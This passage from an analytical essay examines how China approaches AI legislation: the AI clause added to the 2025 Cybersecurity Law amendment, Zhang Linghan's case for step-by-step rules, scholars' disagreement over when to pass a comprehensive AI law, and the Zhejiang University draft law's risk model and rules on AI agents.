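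Zheng Zhifeng accepted that separate laws on data and the other components would follow. He wanted the AI law to collect what already works and leave out what scholars dispute, such as property rights in data (who owns a dataset and can sell it). The draft mostly follows him. It would have companies share data revenue "reasonably" but doesn't specify who is entitled to it. That restraint looks wise, because the legislature has since dealt with part of the problem through unfair competition law, without deciding who owns data. The State Council's 2026 plan, which lists data and property rights as subjects for faster legislation, is also closer to Zheng's approach.

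### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature made its own attempt to fit AI into the older laws when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The first version of the amendment, which it reviewed that September, did not mention AI. Some members of the NPC Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public then asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The Standing Committee passed the amendment with an AI clause on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

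The clause is the new Article 20, under which the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The state also supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, called it a provision of principle (原则性规定) in Huanqiu's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). That description is accurate, because every task in the article belongs to the state, and the company with the scraped text would not have to change anything. AI Safety in China also concluded that the article creates no new binding duties for developers.

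Other parts of the amendment matter more to that company. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their security duties rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan when the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical information infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases. AI companies are subject to these fines because they run networks.

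The amendment also shows that fitting statutes together can be slow. It was partly meant to bring the Cybersecurity Law into line with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) dates the first public consultation to September 2022, so the work took three years. The AI clause took less than two months, probably because it imposed no obligations.

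Reporters and analysts at the time read the Cybersecurity Law's new AI clause as a substitute for an AI law. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described a shift away from a single comprehensive statute, which had stalled. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer, told Caixin that adding clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. He also thought the clause gave future AI safety rules a legal foundation. It may help ministries justify new rules, but it gives them little to build on because it specifies no duties or penalties.

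Later events have not supported the reading of the clause as a substitute for a comprehensive law. The State Council called for faster comprehensive legislation the following May, and in June *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, treated it as settled that China would move ahead with drafting. The clause also does little to prepare for such a law. It puts into one article the kind of promises that fill the promotion chapter of the Scholars' Draft, but it does not address copyright, liability or duplicate assessments, the areas where a new law would have to specify how it relates to the existing ones.

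Zhang Linghan does not appear to have commented publicly on the clause. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), her opinion article for China Daily, appeared four months after the clause took effect and covers China's AI rules from 2022 to 2026 without mentioning it. She writes there that China is still moving towards a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", so she evidently does not think the existing statutes are enough.

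## Her defence of step-by-step legislation in 2025 and 2026

After the State Council published its 2025 legislative work plan without a draft AI Law, Zhang wrote two essays on what the omission meant. One appeared in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the other in Legal Daily. The fullest accessible account of the essays is the English summary in AI Safety in China, which presents them as a single argument.

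Zhang argued that the government had changed its method and was not retreating. Legislative work plans are not rigid blueprints, she wrote, so a missing title does not mean that the government has dropped the bill. She read the new wording as a turn towards updating the whole legal system, because AI needs changes in many laws and not just one new one. She said this could involve:

- adding AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law;
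- issuing small, fast and targeted rules;
- eventually, building towards comprehensive legislation.

She was right that the plans are loose, since the draft AI Law had been listed in them for two years without a bill following. But this weakens her next point, because if a plan's wording is a poor guide to what the government will do, a change in that wording is also poor evidence of a new strategy.

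Better evidence that the government was not retreating came on 12 May 2025, when the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security. AI Safety in China reported that the paper called for faster AI-related legislation, along with agile governance and tiered management. "AI-related legislation" could mean several laws, so the white paper supports Zhang's account of step-by-step legislation as well as her denial of a retreat.

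Her traffic example was a real prospect. The annex to the State Council's 2025 plan lists a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law among the 16 bills to submit that year, with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter. Her method works well here because traffic law already has rules on drivers, vehicles and accidents, and the legislature only has to decide how they apply when software does some of the driving. But the method can be slow, as the ministry had already published a draft revision with an article on automated driving in 2021. It is also harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which no single statute covers.

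### The April 2026 article

Zhang defended the small rules more fully in her China Daily article of 28 April 2026. She went through them in order, from recommendation algorithms to AI companions, and matched each to the problem that prompted it. She described the rules as problem-driven, because regulators respond to risks they can observe and not to hypothetical ones. She also called them application-oriented, because they govern how people use a technology more than how it works, and iterative, because each builds on the last.

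Labelling is her best example of iteration. It began as one duty in the deep synthesis rules and in 2025 became a separate set of measures with supporting national standards. The generative AI rules are a less convincing example. She takes "interim" in their title as a sign that officials left room for a more comprehensive AI law, but the rules were already more than two and a half years old when she wrote.

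All her examples concern online services and content, where the Cyberspace Administration already had powers and experience. They provide little evidence about hospital software or industrial robots, which the Scholars' Draft would also have covered. Her preference for observable risks is also hard to reconcile with that draft, which would have imposed special duties on the largest foundation models because of their scale, before anyone had shown that a particular model caused harm. Waiting for a problem to appear is reasonable when the first cases are small and reversible, as with a misleading recommendation, but it is a much worse policy when the first failure does great damage.

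Near the end she writes that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on the capacity to respond to risks, experiment and refine the rules. She still treats a higher-level legal framework as the eventual goal in her last paragraph, although the earlier remark looks like a change of mind for the lead author of a 96-article draft law.

She does not explain in the article how the transition would happen. Refining departmental rules does not raise their legal rank, so the legislature has to act at some point, but she does not say when or what would prompt it.

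### Did she change her mind?

Since 2024, Zhang has still treated a comprehensive AI law as a goal, or at least a possibility, but she now places it at the end of the legislative process instead of the beginning.

| Text | What comes first | Place of a comprehensive AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Law-journal article, 2024 | A framework statute in the general-provisions style | The starting point, with details to follow |
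| Newspaper essays, 2025 | AI provisions in existing laws, and small, fast and targeted rules | The eventual result |
| *Science* article with Zhou Hui and others, 2025 | Harmonising and simplifying the existing rules | One possible way to do this |
| China Daily article, April 2026 | Targeted responses to new problems | A later stage, with no date |

In her 2024 article she had already called for lawmakers to complete the system in stages, so she can fairly say that she always favoured gradual legislation. But she moved the statute from the first stage in 2024 to the last in 2025. She had used the uncertainty of AI's development as a reason for a short, flexible law, and she now used it as a reason not to hurry with one.

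She may have kept her goal and revised the timetable. In the month the plan came out, she and He Jiaxin were still refining the idea of an open-source exemption, which she would have had little reason to do if she had given up on legislation.

The other reading is that she fitted her argument to official policy. She called for a statute while the State Council's plans listed a draft AI Law, and defended a slower route after the draft was no longer listed. If the technology had been her main reason for changing the order of legislation, she could have made the same argument in 2024, since she already thought its development unpredictable.

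The April 2026 article is some evidence against this second reading. It mentions the comprehensive law only at the end, although the justice minister had already promised faster research on AI legislation. A writer who followed every official signal would probably have said more about the law.

Both readings are partly right. Her goal seems genuine and fairly constant, but she did reverse the order, most likely because of the 2025 plan. That is not necessarily opportunism, since a scholar who wants to influence legislation has to work with the government's timetable, and explaining an official plan is a different task from proposing a law. But the 2025 essays are weak evidence that she would have chosen the slower route herself.

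Her articles appeared in People's Daily, Legal Daily and China Daily, which shows that editors at party and state newspapers found her argument acceptable. It does not show that officials asked for the argument or shared it, or that she privately disagreed with it. China Daily attached a note that the views were not necessarily its own. That paper is written largely for foreign readers, which may explain why she presents the small rules as a distinctive Chinese model.

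MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and a vice president of Zhang's university, wrote in Legal Daily on 24 December 2025 that China should advance AI legislation. Seven months earlier, the same newspaper had published Zhang's explanation of why there was no rush.

### Her prediction and the May 2026 plan

The 2026 plan supports much of what Zhang wrote a year earlier. AI legislation was still on the agenda, and the plan's second clause, on data, algorithms and important uses of AI, looks much like the system-wide approach she had described.

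She was less accurate about the pace of legislation. In 2025 she had put a comprehensive law at the end of a long process, and within twelve months the State Council wanted to speed it up. By then the legislature had added only a clause of principle to one law and ministries had issued a few more rules, which is little for a first stage. However, "eventually" is too vague to be clearly wrong, and the State Council has not produced a bill. If a draft does not reach the legislature for several years, her timetable will look about right.

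The word "basic" (基础性) in Caixin's November headline is a little closer to her original proposal, because a basic law in this sense would lay a foundation for other rules, much as a statute in the general-provisions style would. But the word is only a description of a law that nobody outside government has seen.

Zhang does not appear to have commented publicly on AI legislation since the May plan, so it is unclear whether she now wants the statute sooner.

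### Should China wait?

Other scholars, including Zhi Zhenfeng, have argued more directly about timing. In his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi supports the same order as Zhang's 2025 essays, with separate rules first and a single law once conditions are ripe. He thinks the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand the patterns in AI's development, its uses in industry, and the existing rules and how regulators apply them.

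These conditions are sensible, but a legislature couldn't use them to decide when to start. The first may never be fully met while AI keeps changing, because lawmakers can always understand a technology better, and Zhi does not say how much understanding would be enough. The third is much easier to satisfy, because regulators have been applying AI rules since 2022.

His more serious objection is that, because AI has such varied uses, a law covering all of them risks becoming a set of empty principles, while rules for a single field can be precise. This counts against Zhang's general-provisions style, and the promotion chapter of the Scholars' Draft shows that the risk is real.

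Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, offers a partial answer in the same interview. He wants legislation to focus on a top-level framework with two layers. The first would identify the social values and rights that everyone in the industry must consider, and the second would settle who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Under the second layer, for example, a law could name the regulator that assesses a hospital's AI tool and stop another regulator from repeating the assessment, without predicting what the next generation of tools will do. This is probably the best case for an early framework law, though such a law would have to choose between ministries more clearly than Zhang's draft did.

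Yao Xu of Fudan University goes further than Zhi. In an interview, Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), he argues that an all-encompassing law is "by no means the best path". He says that a new technology's broader effects may take about ten years to become visible, and that AI is developing too quickly for a hastily written law to keep up. He wants regulators to move fast in small steps within the existing system.

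Zhang's main cautionary example is Europe. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and revising those laws often took three or four years. By the time the new laws took effect, she says, Europe was already reconsidering its rules, and the countries that had copied them had little room to adjust. She expects the EU to find its AI Act similarly hard to change.

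This is a good argument against a long, detailed statute, but a weaker one against a framework law that lets regulators change the details, which is what Zhang proposed in 2024. Yao's own example also shows that small rules can be slow to change, since a departmental rule's low rank does not force regulators to revise it. He notes that companies have filed nearly 800 models under the generative AI rules, and that after almost three years it is worth discussing whether the filing system needs reform.

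Yao and Zhang both praise rapid, targeted rules, but they disagree about what should follow them. Zhang regards them as steps towards a higher-level framework. When asked what a future comprehensive law should contain, Yao mostly explained why he would prefer to improve China's existing tools.

The legislature's staff also seem cautious. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes an article by Wang Hongyu, of the Legislative Affairs Commission, that builds on his 2024 speech. MLex found new priorities in the article but also continuity with earlier policy thinking. That continuity fits the unchanged wording on AI in the Standing Committee's plan the next month.

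Shi Jianzhong's call to move ahead is the clearest contrast to Zhang's position, but the two may want the same laws and disagree only on how soon to write them. Shi asked for legislation to promote the "healthy development" of AI. Both annual plans use that phrase, and it does not commit anyone to a single statute.

Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reported that a growing number of court disputes had strengthened calls for a comprehensive legal framework. In September the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which covers deepfakes, using AI to obtain and disclose personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving autonomous vehicles, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). Judges therefore have guidance on autonomous vehicle accidents, a problem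 close to the one Zhang Linghan wanted a revised traffic law to address.

This makes waiting less harmful, since victims can sue under existing law and judges have some common guidance. Zhi would also consider this useful experience, because he wants court cases and local experiments to inform a later national law. *AI立法地方探路* (Liaowang, 2026) likewise describes local AI legislation as a way to explore future safety rules. But courts act mainly after harm occurs, and local legislatures cannot settle national questions such as copyright.

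### The Zhejiang University draft

Scholars at Zhejiang University have meanwhile written another complete draft law, which, like the Scholars' Draft, has no official status. They presented the first version on 24 September 2026. Red Star News (2026) reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* that they cut the draft from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters, over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision. They also visited more than 20 companies and worked on the draft alongside research for two local regulations in Hangzhou.

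Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to three complaints from companies: duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and a heavy burden on small firms. Cheng Ying had raised much the same problems of duplication and small-firm burdens in the 2024 symposium. The persistence of these problems is evidence against relying on small rules for long. Each rule may be sensible on its own, but a company has to comply with all of them, and the agency that writes the next one has little reason to remove the overlap.

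The draft's central idea is that risk comes from a mismatch between a system and its task. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, breaks this into three parts. Execution capability (能) has four levels, from assistance to autonomous action. Cognitive maturity (智) also has four levels and covers qualities such as accuracy, recognising abnormal inputs and allowing a human to take over. The task (事) has a low, general or high impact. According to an essay on the same theory in 二十一世紀, many separate AI risks result from a mismatch between capability and maturity.

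The hospital triage tool's task would count as high-impact because it affects life and health. But a tool that only advises a nurse has less capability to act than one that assigns patients to beds by itself, so the same level of maturity might be enough for the first and not for the second. If the tool performed badly in emergencies, Sun would move it to easier work rather than scrap it. Under the Scholars' Draft, the main question is whether the tool is critical AI, which is simpler for the company but takes less account of how the hospital uses it.

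This would probably not lighten the burden on companies. The three scales produce 48 combinations, and companies would have to assess each version of a system for a particular use and setting, then reassess it when the system or task changed. A small firm might find these assessments harder than filling in the same form twice. Sun says the group still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result should affect liability.

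The group released a second version on 7 November, with rules for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, illustrates them with a takeaway order. An agent asked only to compare two restaurants' prices may not place an order, and if the user has fixed the dish and the budget, the agent may not change either. For transfers and other actions that could do serious or irreversible damage, the rules require human confirmation in proportion to the risk, or limits the user has set beforehand.

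Under the draft, if the agent orders the wrong meal anyway, the Civil Code's existing rules determine whether the order binds the user, based on what the user authorised and what the restaurant could reasonably believe. Who pays for the loss is a separate question, which depends on each company's fault, control and contribution to the error. The user can complain to the company that provided the agent without first finding out whose model or payment tool failed. Companies holding relevant records should normally answer a request for them within 15 working days.

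Both sides of the timing dispute can use this example. The scholars needed a new version within seven weeks of the first, which supports Yao's warning about writing everything into one law. But the new rules cover contracts, consumer complaints and competition, and no single ministry is responsible for all three. The draft's competition rule would stop a platform that already opens its ordering interface to agents from rejecting a rival's agent without good reason. Under the sequence Zhang set out in 2025, a regulator could start with a targeted rule on permissions and records, while the courts would continue to handle disputes over wrong orders under the Civil Code until the legislature took them up.
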